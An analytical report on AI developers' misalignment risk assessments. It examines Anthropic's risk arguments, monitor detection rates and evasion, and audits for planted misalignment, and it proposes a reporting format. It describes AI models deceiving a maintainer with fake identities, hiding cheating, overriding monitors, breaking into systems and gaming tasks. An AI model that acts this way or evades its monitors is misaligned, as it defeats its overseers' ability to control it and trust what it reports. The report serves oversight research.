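| Known | High, since it has been seen | Low (claim 2) | Low (claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (claim 3) | No separate estimate | Somewhat low (claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low when combined with harm (claim 4) | Low when combined with probability (claim 4) | Low (claim 5) |

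A product is small if any one factor is small enough, so the argument that risk is low can rest on a different factor for each kind of misalignment. Because known misalignment is common, the argument there depends entirely on its mildness and on the safeguards. When Anthropic published the report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of AISI's hacking exercise, in which Mythos 5 pressured a software maintainer with fake identities. Its estimate of how bad known misalignment can get therefore left out one of the worst known cases.

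For pervasive misalignment, the risk rating depends almost entirely on such misalignment being very unlikely. Mowshowitz accepts that it is, but rejects claim 6. If such misalignment existed, it would already have escaped detection, so he sees little reason to expect anyone to stop its effects. Anthropic's own experience partly answers this objection. Its 24-hour review missed the recklessness of early Mythos Preview versions, but monitoring of staff use then caught it, so a tendency that escapes the tests can still show up in actions. But those versions were mostly not trying to hide anything, so the example can't support a claim much stronger than "somewhat likely".

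Mowshowitz also found a problem with how the risks add up. Claim 8 rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low", and the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts. Yet Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low" overall, and that it had chosen "low" because of the added uncertainty. If "low" means the same thing in Claim 8 as in the overall rating, the overall rating couldn't have been "very low".

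### Dangers that are not on the list

Anthropic's treatment of pathways it did not list is the least supported part of its overall risk estimate. The company thought hard about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe, listed the pathways it found and argued against each one. Mowshowitz objects that dangers Anthropic has already prepared for are a biased sample. The list would be better evidence about unforeseen dangers if Anthropic had designed its safeguards without knowing what was on it.

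He also thinks several of the pathways require an almost cartoonish villain, while the harm from OpenAI's agents in July was mostly incidental. They disrupted part of the company's training process without trying to sabotage research.

Anthropic had anticipated some of this in April. Its threat model included harm that a model causes as a side effect, and Anthropic claimed only that the listed pathways, together with others that the same safeguards would address, cover the vast majority of the risk. This makes the list easier to defend, since a safeguard against deliberate sabotage will often stop accidental damage too. But the claim also depends on which unlisted dangers the safeguards would address. The break-ins during cybersecurity tests are discouraging because they happened in places that the main monitoring system did not cover.

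### One assumption under several claims

Much of the sum relies on claim 1, even though claim 1 isn't one of its terms. Anthropic treats the absence of warning signs as evidence that severe misalignment is absent, which is reasonable only if a misaligned model would have given warning signs. It uses this inference in claims 3 and 4 to argue that unknown misalignment is unlikely or does little harm, and in claim 5 to argue that monitors would catch a model misbehaving. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if claim 1 were false, and the report lists as a limitation that the model's covert capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes.

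The evidence for claim 1 comes from tests in which models did badly at reasoning opaquely, keeping secrets and disguising what they were doing. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but he doubts this evidence because a model with strong covert capabilities might conceal them in a test. This problem is real but limited, because the model would have to underperform consistently across many tests, and start doing so before it became good at hiding.

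Anthropic found in April that Mythos Preview was more reliable than earlier models at keeping its reasoning hidden. An assumption that holds for one model can therefore fail for a later one, even if the argument that relies on it hasn't changed.

An invented example shows how much a shared assumption can matter. Suppose a developer has three safeguards: an alignment audit before release, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, and a later review of its completed work. Each lets 30 percent of serious problems through. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all three is

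0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

or 2.7 percent. Now suppose that all three work only if the model can't hide what it is doing. There is a 10 percent chance that it can, and each safeguard then lets 90 percent through. The expected share becomes

(0.9 × 0.3³) + (0.1 × 0.9³) = 0.0243 + 0.0729 = 0.0972

or 9.7 percent, about 3.6 times as much. Three quarters of the total comes from the one case in ten where the assumption is false.

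Careful testing of each safeguard would not fully correct the error. Averaged over both cases, each lets 36 percent through, and multiplying those averages gives 4.7 percent, still less than half the true figure of 9.7 percent. Adding a fourth safeguard of the same kind lowers the true figure only to 7.3 percent, while halving the chance that the assumption is false lowers it to 6.2 percent. In this example, a developer gains more from better evidence about whether models can hide than from another safeguard that relies on the assumption that they can't.

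Nuclear engineers call this common-cause failure. The Fukushima plant had several backup generators, but in 2011 one tsunami disabled nearly all of its backup power.

The example also helps explain the August decision. Anthropic's best guess about its models could have stayed the same while the chance that an important assumption was wrong went up, which would raise expected harm. Under the company's own definition of risk, greater uncertainty was a reason for a higher estimate, so presenting it as extra caution on top of a "very low" result understates its effect on the estimate.

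### What outside reviewers could check

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since the pilot, with very different access each time. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts and other internal material, and let the reviewers interview staff. METR (2026) then reviewed two successive versions of the report on Opus 4.6, again without redactions. METR found the evidence in the later version generally clear but wanted more analysis in places (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026).

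The August argument about misalignment got a shallower review, which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described as "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but did not change their conclusions.

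The lack of access was the more serious limit. Someone who reads only a risk report can check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence and whether the claims contradict each other. But they can't do the kind of checking Claim 1 requires, such as searching the logs for an incident the company missed or testing whether Model 2 can disguise its reasoning.

There is some direct evidence that access matters. Anthropic missed the January break-in when it first searched its transcripts for such incidents. It found the transcripts in August, while preparing material to share with METR.

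METR's work on a separate risk, that AI could speed up AI research dangerously, illustrates the difference between a risk rating and the argument for it. In February, Anthropic had rated this risk "very low" too. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* judged that the company had not adequately supported that conclusion. METR had much greater access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. This time it agreed that the catastrophic risk in July had been low, but it also had a more useful finding that the rating alone doesn't convey, which was that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress because of AI.

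Deep access lets reviewers see evidence that they can't always share with readers. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. METR could state its main conclusions freely and describe what was missing. But much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement about it instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement, because METR doesn't sell the models, but readers still can't examine the redacted evidence themselves.

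Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of auditing is premature because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify. The August report partly meets this complaint. Mowshowitz called its central equation an accounting identity, true by definition and not obviously useful, and then went through it claim by claim, saying which he accepted and which he didn't. Nobody could have done that with the bare words "very low". The eight claims still lack a statement of which observations would prove each of them wrong.

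### What "low" means without a number

Anthropic has given no numerical range for "very low" or "low". Mowshowitz is inclined to call the August risk "medium", but notes that nobody has strictly defined these terms. Without a scale, we can't tell whether they disagree about how large the risk is or only about what to call it.

In 1951, an American intelligence estimate warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who helped produce it, later asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

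Organisations have since defined such words differently. "Very unlikely" means a probability of at most 10 percent to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and 5 to 20 percent to American intelligence agencies. Anthropic uses the same phrase for the likelihood of severe pervasive misalignment. A 10 percent chance of that would be alarming, so the company presumably means a far lower probability, but readers have to guess how low. Publishing a scale would only partly solve this problem. David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that people misread the climate panel's phrases even with the definitions available, and recommended printing the numbers beside the words.

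Verbal scales can also rank risks in the wrong order. Tony Cox, who criticised the terrorism formula, showed in 2008 that charts combining frequency and severity categories can give the larger of two risks the lower rating. These charts are least reliable when frequent harms are mild and rare harms are severe, which is roughly the pattern Anthropic has described in its own models.

The rating is particularly hard to interpret because it concerns a risk of raising another risk. Suppose the likelihood of a global catastrophe is 2 percent. An action that raises it by half, the kind Anthropic prioritizes, adds 1 percentage point. If the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking such an action, it adds 1 in 100,000 to the chance of catastrophe. If the chance is 1 in 50, it adds 1 in 5,000. Many people would call either figure very low, but for a catastrophe that killed everyone alive, they amount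 to about 80,000 and 1.6 million expected deaths.

Anthropic clarified that it meant the April rating to hold for both marginal and absolute risk, though the clarification doesn't quantify either. Marginal risk is what Anthropic's systems add to the danger from other developers' systems, while absolute risk is what the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. Including absolute risk prevents a company from excusing a dangerous model on the grounds that its competitors' models are as dangerous.

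The obvious alternative is to rate risk with numbers. Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment for nuclear plants and spacecraft, and Wisakanto and colleagues adapted it to AI. An assessor traces the steps from a property of the system to a harm in the world, assigns bands of likelihood and severity, writes down the assumptions behind each estimate, and combines the results in a report card. Anthropic's August argument already has most of this structure but lacks the likelihood and severity bands.

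A company might reasonably worry that if it published a range for its risk estimate, newspapers would print only the upper figure. Suppose Anthropic put the probability of severe pervasive misalignment between 0.1 and 10 percent, and the unmitigated fraction between 20 and 50 percent. Their product could be from 0.02 to 5 percent, a 250-fold range, even before anyone estimated the harm.

Numbers can also create false confidence. An American study of reactor safety, published in 1975, put the risk of a nuclear accident far below that of many everyday dangers. Reviewers later concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later. The reviewers still recommended using the method more widely, because it set out the steps to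 an accident clearly enough for people to find the mistakes.

That seems the right lesson for AI. Readers can see from a 250-fold range how little is known, but they can't see that from "very low". A single number with no range would be worse than either. The range also shows where research would help most, since in the example above the probability contributes a factor of 100 and the safeguards only a factor of 2.5.

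### Is "riskier than the last model" better supported?

A comparison of two models' risks can be sound even when both estimates are poor. If an assessor overestimates both risks by the same unknown factor, the ratio between them is still correct. In April, Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with a recent predecessor, using similar methods and considering the same kinds of threat, so some of its errors probably canceled out.

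The comparison also requires fewer facts. Anthropic needed to know roughly how large every term was to call the risk "very low", but only that changes in use, severity and safeguards had outweighed the improvement in behaviour to call it higher than before. If serious misaligned actions roughly halved, as some measured kinds of misbehaviour did, those changes had to slightly more than double the risk. That is plausible for a model so much more capable and more heavily used, although better monitoring lowered the risk.

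Errors that affect the two models' assessments unequally mostly strengthen the conclusion that Mythos Preview is riskier than Opus 4.6. A more capable model is better at recognising tests and concealing its reasoning, so hidden misalignment would be more likely to distort Mythos Preview's results. Correcting for this would raise its estimated risk by more than Opus 4.6's, and would also weaken the claim that its risk is very low. Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview was riskier than its predecessors is therefore better supported than its statement that the risk was very low, although both are judgements.

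The better-supported statement, that a model is riskier than the last one, is also less useful because it isn't enough to decide whether to deploy the model. Small increases also accumulate. If each release doubled the risk, six releases would multiply it by 64, and a label as broad as "very low" might cover the whole increase. Anthropic's labels didn't change between October 2025 and April 2026, apart from a qualifying phrase, even though it judged that the risk had risen.

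Ratings are harder to compare when the method changes. The April rating covered six pathways, all inside Anthropic, while the August rating covered eight, including two in other organisations, and applied to two models together. Even if the terms were perfectly defined, "very low" in April and "low" in August would be ratings of slightly different things. METR (2026) now thinks that assessing a whole company periodically is more promising than assessing a single model at release. The August rating is already partly a company assessment, because so much of its case concerns how Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of the models.

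### No more capable, so no riskier?

Anthropic doesn't write a full risk assessment for every model. In May 2026 it concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance capabilities beyond those of its most capable model, so it could rely on an existing analysis. In July it reasoned similarly about Opus 5. Anthropic infers that a model will be no riskier if it is no more capable than one whose risk the company has already accepted.

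For models with the same permissions, capability determines the most harm a failure can do and affects how well safeguards work, but it doesn't determine how often a model misbehaves or how widely people use it. A model slightly less capable than Mythos 5 could pose more risk if it were twice as reckless, or if ten times as many people gave it access to their files.

Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 on tasks that rewarded cheating. According to Mowshowitz, this version carried out a simulated attack that released models did not, and it often tried to hide its cheating or override its monitor when researchers told it that they would check. The extra training changed its behaviour far more than it could have changed its general ability, so comparing capability alone would have missed the difference.

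Anthropic had also, in effect, warned against this inference before using it. In April it wrote that alignment is very sensitive to the details of a model's final training, so its assessment did not trivially extend to similar later models. In the pilot, Anthropic had also applied a stricter rule, extending its verdict only to models with similar capabilities and risk profiles. That rule covered Opus 4.1 but excluded Sonnet 4.5 and even Haiku 4.5, the smallest model in its generation.

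The conclusion may well be right for Opus 5. Anthropic found it better aligned than Mythos 5, and a model that is better behaved and no more capable should pose less risk if it is used as much and in the same ways. This argument relies heavily on the alignment results, which leave uncertainty about rare failures.

To be valid, the inference would need four comparisons instead of one. Expected harm can't rise if, for each kind of task, people use the new model no more than the old one, it fails no more often, its failures do no more harm, and safeguards stop at least as large a share of that harm. Evidence about capability covers the third condition and part of the fourth. A developer would have to establish the rest from alignment tests and usage records, and it can't have complete usage records on the day of release.

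## How system cards could report capability, reach and misalignment separately

Readers comparing the risks of two models can find a great deal in developers' documents about the models' behaviour and ability, but much less about how people use them.

The Anthropic system card for Mythos Preview is about 245 pages long, and about 90 of those pages cover alignment. It has no chapter on how people use the model. Anthropic's separate risk update covers deployment and usage in two paragraphs, which describe extensive use inside the company but give no count of sessions or actions.

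The summaries also combine capability, reach and misalignment. Anthropic's February report on Opus 4.6 put "Current usage and capabilities" in one row of its overview table. The April update added propensities to that row, even though the three moved in different directions with Mythos Preview. The body of the update does better, because it assesses attempts and their chances of success separately.

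OpenAI organises its cards around its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version sorts models by whether they reach "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in AI self-improvement. Its possible safeguards against a misaligned model include alignment with human values and oversight. Because the framework treats capability as the hazard and alignment as one of several protections, a developer could offset worse behaviour with better monitoring without the reader seeing either change.

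OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 included a useful misalignment rate. In a sample of real ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI's monitor flagged about 2.1 percent of the reasoning model's responses as deceptive, compared with 4.8 percent for the earlier o3. A few days before, OpenAI had announced that ChatGPT was about to reach 700 million weekly users, but it did not combine that figure with the deception rate to estimate risk.

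Google DeepMind publishes a short model card and a separate report under its Frontier Safety Framework. For Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, the report treated misalignment as an exploratory topic. Google mainly tested whether the model was good enough at stealth and at understanding its own situation to undermine human control. Those tests measure ability, so a model could fail them all and still delete a customer's files through carelessness.

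| Documents | Misalignment | Capability | Reach | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Many rates from tests and real use | Benchmarks and thresholds | Described in words | Monitoring coverage and detection rates, with some details removed |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 (August 2025) | Some rates, including one from real use | Benchmarks and thresholds | Means of access, with little on volume | Mostly safeguards against misuse |
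| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Mostly the ability to evade oversight | Benchmarks and thresholds | Means of access, with little on volume | Brief |

### What the law makes developers publish

The European Commission published the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary but gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed. The safety and security chapter, which covers the most advanced models, divides sources of risk much as this report does. It lists capabilities, propensities, and a third group it calls affordances and other sources, which includes access to tools, human oversight and the number of users.

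Before placing each such model on the market, signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on it. They must describe the model's capabilities, propensities and expected use, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and explain why they consider the risk acceptable. They may give the estimate in words instead of numbers. For their most capable models, they generally have to update the report at least every six months.

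The public gets much less information than the regulator. Signatories need to publish only a summary, and only as far as that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They may also remove sensitive details. Readers may therefore get only a few paragraphs, while the regulator holds most of what they would need to compare two models.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires more publication but less detail. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. The public does not see these summaries, though they cover the kind of use that mattered most for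 Mythos Preview.

SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic uses a similar definition for legal compliance, but in its Responsible Scaling Policy the term refers to the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human survival. An incident that killed 100 people would count as a catastrophe under SB 53 but probably not under Anthropic's policy. System cards should therefore include the definition alongside any statement that "catastrophic risk is low."

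Whether the law covers a model also depends on how much computing was used to train it. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later stages of training. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic has disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than that, even some that advanced the frontier. If Anthropic's figure includes every stage, the duty to publish does not apply to those models, although Anthropic issues cards for its major releases anyway. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, so its rules should cover more of these models.

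Neither law requires a developer to publish failure rates with the number of trials behind them, the volume of use, or the share of harmful actions that its monitors catch. Anthropic supported the state laws, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency alone is no longer sufficient. That is right, since a company can accurately describe a dangerous deployment and still go ahead with it. But a government that wanted to intervene would need the figures that these laws don't require.

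### A test of reporting capability alone

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about using one capability measure to limit AI development. Although the dispute was not about system cards, it shows how much a reader can learn from capability alone.

*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported Jakub Pachocki's original proposal on November 23. Under the proposal, developers would commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross one until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

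Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model reads text in short pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. Its loss is

Loss = −average of log(probability given to the token that actually came next)

and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, in effect, as unsure as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers measure it after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning, which rewards it for doing tasks well.

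Pachocki published the figures for 13 OpenAI models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position but thought shared safety measures were more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

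Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 with the company's own loss curve, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, partly because it does not reflect reinforcement learning. Faisal reports that OpenAI's own models illustrate the problem. The scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

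| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz noticed that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the progress in that time came from later training.

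Developers could also game the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of an extremely capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model assigns probability zero to any token containing that letter, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite. An auditor would spot that trick at once but might miss a subtler one, and it isn't always clear what counts as a trick. For example, a company might have good reasons to change how it divides text into tokens.

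Larsen and colleagues still support the limit. They argue that leaving out later training makes the proposal incomplete but not harmful, and that companies could improve a rough standard once they had one. They would want a reasonable third party to judge compliance, but OpenAI has not named one. OpenAI also has not said where the first limit should be or what would happen to a company that broke it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

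That defence works for a limit, because slowing capability growth a little may be better than not slowing it. It works less well for a report, where an incomplete number can mislead. Even a perfect capability score would not show how a model behaves. In Anthropic's simulated hacking test, for example, Mythos 5.1 behaved far better than the less capable Mythos 5.

Neither company proposed relying on capability alone. OpenAI would set the first limit according to whether people can still monitor what models do. Faisal describes a counterproposal by Kaplan that combines a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) likewise recommends paying as much attention to monitoring, and to the share of development work that AI does, as to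 performance. Monitoring is part of vulnerability, and the share of development work is part of reach. Kaplan's counterproposal, as Faisal describes it, omits the rate of misaligned actions, even though a monitor's quality matters much less if the model rarely does anything wrong.

### A format with separate parts

A better system card would give separate figures for capability, reach and misalignment alongside the final verdict. The developer would fill in the same table for every model.

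| Part | What the developer would report |
|---|---|
| Misalignment | Rate of misaligned actions in each severity class and kind of task, with the number of trials and an upper bound |
| Capability | Worst harm plausible from one action, with the permissions the model has and with those it could obtain |
| Reach | Number of actions per week, list of permissions, share of actions without human approval, and time between human checks |
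| Vulnerability | Share of activity monitored, detection rates, and how much damage people can undo and how fast |
| Verdict | Rating with a numerical range, the assumptions it depends on, and the changes that would end its validity |

Severity classes prevent a fall in trivial failures from hiding a rise in serious ones. Four might be enough:

- **Class 1:** someone can undo the harm within an hour, and it affects only the user who gave the task.
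- **Class 2:** the harm costs days of work or affects people who did not ask the model for anything.
- **Class 3:** the harm is irreversible or seriously damages an outside person or organisation.
- **Class 4:** the harm reaches the legal threshold for catastrophe, or makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely.

By this scale, ending a colleague's evaluation job would be class 2, and publishing malicious software that outsiders then run would be class 3.

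An upper bound matters most in the higher classes, where a developer may have seen at most one or two cases. Suppose it finds two class 3 actions in 40,000 independent sessions. The observed rate is 1 in 20,000, but a true rate as high as about 1 in 6,400 would still produce two or fewer cases 5 percent of the time. This assumes that reviewers notice every case. If they catch only 80 percent of failures planted as a check, the upper bound rises to about 1 in 5,100, so the card should report that detection rate too.

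Each rate also needs a note on where it came from. Mythos Preview's 0.3 percent rate of destructive actions comes from a simulated test, but *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* presents it as a finding about production, which would be much stronger evidence. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* says the model seems more aware of tests than Opus 4.6, then immediately gives the 29 percent figure for how often it privately suspected a test. This makes the figure look like proof of an increase, although it has no baseline. Even careful writers will keep making these mistakes as long as the setting and the baseline appear many pages from the number.

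The worst harm a model could plausibly cause does not depend on whether it would try to. To measure it, testers could instruct a version without the usual refusals to do as much damage as possible in a sealed copy of a real system, then record the highest class of harm it reached. They would repeat the test with wider permissions, because models sometimes obtain access that nobody gave them.

The developer should report internal and outside use separately, because access and supervision differ so much that an average over both would describe neither.

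### The format applied to Mythos Preview

Anthropic's public documents from April, with a little help from others' summaries, fill in roughly half of the table.

| Item | Public information | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in tests | Destructive actions in 0.3% of runs of one simulated test | Rates and upper bounds by severity class |
| Misalignment in staff use | Attempts to get around restrictions in under 0.01% of responses | Separate rates for the final version |
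| Sensitivity of the audit | Found planted misalignment in earlier exercises but missed it in the latest of four | Chance of finding a narrow trigger |
| Capability | May be able to do every task in the six risk pathways under ideal conditions | Worst plausible harm from one action |
| Volume of use | Wide and heavy inside the company, limited outside | Number of sessions or actions |
| Permissions | Opportunity for most actions in the pathways, but no control over access rights | Permissions by system |
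| Supervision | Settings with and without frequent human interaction | Share of each, and time between checks |
| Monitoring coverage | Sampling rates from 0.02% to 100%, depending on the kind of use | Share of all activity in each group |
| Detection | From almost 0% to 100%, depending on the test | Rate for the whole process, including human review |
| Reversibility | Monitoring protects against threats the company can recover from | Share of damage undone, and how quickly |
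| Verdict | Very low, but higher than for previous models | Numerical range |

Misalignment is the best documented of the three. Besides running the destructive-action tests, Anthropic told models not to cheat on tasks that involved operating a computer's graphical interface, then measured how often they did. *Section 4a*, an online summary of the card's alignment chapter, gives the rates as 3.8 percent for Mythos Preview, 31.6 percent for Opus 4.6 and 20.6 percent for Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview's rate is a large improvement in obeying an explicit instruction, but cheating on a test task would mostly belong in the lowest severity class.

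Anthropic has tested the sensitivity of its audits four times on models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. The latest of these models added bugs to code only after it had worked in several sessions that shared the same memory file. The audit missed this, although Anthropic's monitoring caught the harmful behaviour. Anthropic pointed out that such a model would do no harm in the company's current use, because nothing there triggers the behaviour. A new tool that gave models a shared memory could change that, so it belongs on the list of changes that would invalidate the verdict.

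On capability, Anthropic conceded that Mythos Preview may be able to do everything the six pathways require if it has enough computing, no monitoring and the chance to fail and try again. The company therefore relied mainly on the model's difficulty in doing such things secretly and without practice. In a test where models try to complete a hidden side task, Mythos Preview succeeded unnoticed about 3.8 percent of the time when reasoning at length in writing, while earlier models almost never did. That rate is still low, but it may understate what the model could do because Anthropic did not train it specifically for this test.

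The figures for detection are unusually frank, and they show why a single percentage would not do. Anthropic's main monitor, in the version used in April, gave these results:

| Test of the monitor | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Invented transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
| Hidden side tasks, with the model's written reasoning | 97% |
| A set of difficult cases | 87% |
| The same cases between two long stretches of harmless text | 32% |
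| Real internal sessions chosen for recklessness or security risk | 5 of 7 |
| The best attack found by a METR researcher | almost 0% |

There were only seven real sessions, which are the most relevant to the known problems with Mythos Preview. The monitor caught five of them, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 29 to 96 percent. An older version had caught six. The 32 percent figure probably exaggerates the monitor's weakness, since in practice the monitor examines a long session many times rather than once. Anthropic did not test the whole process, from first flag to human review, against transcripts written to evade it.

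So an outsider trying to calculate expected harm for Mythos Preview would have rough values for the failure rate and parts of the unmitigated fraction, but no numbers for volume or severity, the two factors Anthropic blamed for the increase in risk. Anthropic could let readers test its comparison by publishing ratios instead of absolute figures. It could report that Mythos Preview took, say, five times as many actions a week for staff as Opus 4.6 and worked twice as long between human checks.

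A system card could list the assumptions behind its risk rating in a few lines. The rating for Mythos Preview assumes that the model cannot reliably hide what it is doing, that its written reasoning stays informative, and that it does not know the monitors' weak points. Anthropic could not take the second assumption for granted, because an error had exposed the model's reasoning to the reward system in about 8 percent of reinforcement learning episodes. Readers could then see which discoveries would undermine the rating, and check later whether anyone had made them.

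### Stale figures, secrets and flattering scores

Reach changes after release, so a figure for it goes out of date faster than a test result. If use doubles every three months and nothing else changes, a six-month-old report understates expected harm by a factor of four. Even a prompt report is somewhat out of date when published. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic's August report covered events only up to July 15, a delay that now seems long, though it would have seemed fine a year earlier.

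Regular updates help, and a developer can also set limits beyond which the rating no longer applies. The rating might hold for up to 10 million actions a week, with no permission to change live customer data and with a person reviewing the work at least every two hours. Going beyond any of these limits would require a new assessment. Aircraft makers similarly certify a plane for a maximum weight and a range of speeds, and an airline that wants to exceed them cannot rely on the old certificate.

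Companies will object that usage figures are commercially sensitive, since competitors could use them to estimate revenue or learn which internal tasks a company has automated. Reporting usage in broad bands, or as a ratio to the previous model's, would remove much of this problem. Risk estimates are rarely precise enough to need more than an order of magnitude. The objection is also weaker than it was a year ago, because companies that now publish other sensitive information could also publish how often their staff use a model. OpenAI and Anthropic have published loss curves, which developers used to guard closely. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents' actions, and how it allocates computing.

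Security is a better reason for secrecy. Anthropic admits that its monitoring relies "to a significant extent on security by obscurity". It removed descriptions of the main weaknesses from the public version of its update to keep them out of search results and training data, partly because it worried that a future model would learn about them. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to guess the most important weaknesses, the model did not name these, and Anthropic would have lost that advantage by publishing them.

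A developer can publish how often a monitor fails without explaining how to make it fail. Anthropic reported that the best human attack almost always got through, but it left out the method. Readers also need to know if a safeguard works only while the model doesn't know about it, because a single leak could remove the protection.

Confidential review can cover much of what remains. Anthropic planned to show the removed passages to some outside reviewers and ask them whether the removals were justified. It has since said it will embed evaluators from several independent organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams, to verify safety practices and report incidents. Reviewers need the right to describe what is missing, so that readers at least know how much was left out. METR did this when it listed the important evidence about AI research at Anthropic that it could and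 could not discuss.

Separate scores also give a company more chances to advertise its best one. "Best aligned" makes a better headline than a rating of overall risk, and a developer with four scores will nearly always have improved at least one. A single rating avoids this by combining improvements and declines, but readers then can't see either separately.

A fixed format would limit selective quotation. If every developer used the same rows, a missing row would be obvious, and journalists would know to ask for it. Developers could also agree to include the overall verdict whenever they quote part of it, as lenders in many countries must show the annual cost of a loan next to an attractive monthly payment. SB 53 already forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though it is unclear whether a true but selective claim about alignment would count as one. Some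 cherry-picking would remain, but that is a smaller problem than the present one, in which readers who distrust the headline have no figures to check it against.

### One model, one company, or everything in use

A system card describes one model, but several models may share the same permissions, monitors and staff. An assessment of standard Opus 4.6 would not have covered a version of it that refuses fewer requests or a version of Sonnet 4.5 made for government customers, so Anthropic had to add assessments of both to its February risk report.

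METR therefore assesses companies. It does so periodically rather than at each public release because it studies the danger from agents that developers use internally, and much of that use happens before a release or without one. Safeguards also belong mostly to the company rather than to any one model. If the system cards for two successive models both count the same team of reviewers, each model may look well supervised even though the team has twice as much to read.

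The combined risk from a company's models also matters. If a company runs five models and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a class 3 incident in a month, the chance that at least one does is about 1 in 200. Readers could miss this if each system card reported only one model's risk. Agents can also affect one another, as they did in AISI's hacking exercise.

But if company reports replaced model verdicts, customers would lose information they need to choose a model, as would engineers deciding which one may edit a live database. A company's total could stay level because it retired a reckless model in the same month that it introduced a more dangerous one, and only separate figures would show the change. A new model can also change a company's risk before the next quarterly report. Staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before Anthropic published anything about it, and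 under a three-month schedule the gap could have been twice as long.

System cards and periodic company reports can work together, and Anthropic's system of cards and risk reports is already close to that. It lacks figures for reach and a better rule for when to report. A developer should fill in a model's rows before staff begin to use it widely, rather than when outsiders get access, and revise them at release. In its periodic report, the company would then combine the entries for all its models, check the shared safeguards once, and include models it never plans to sell.

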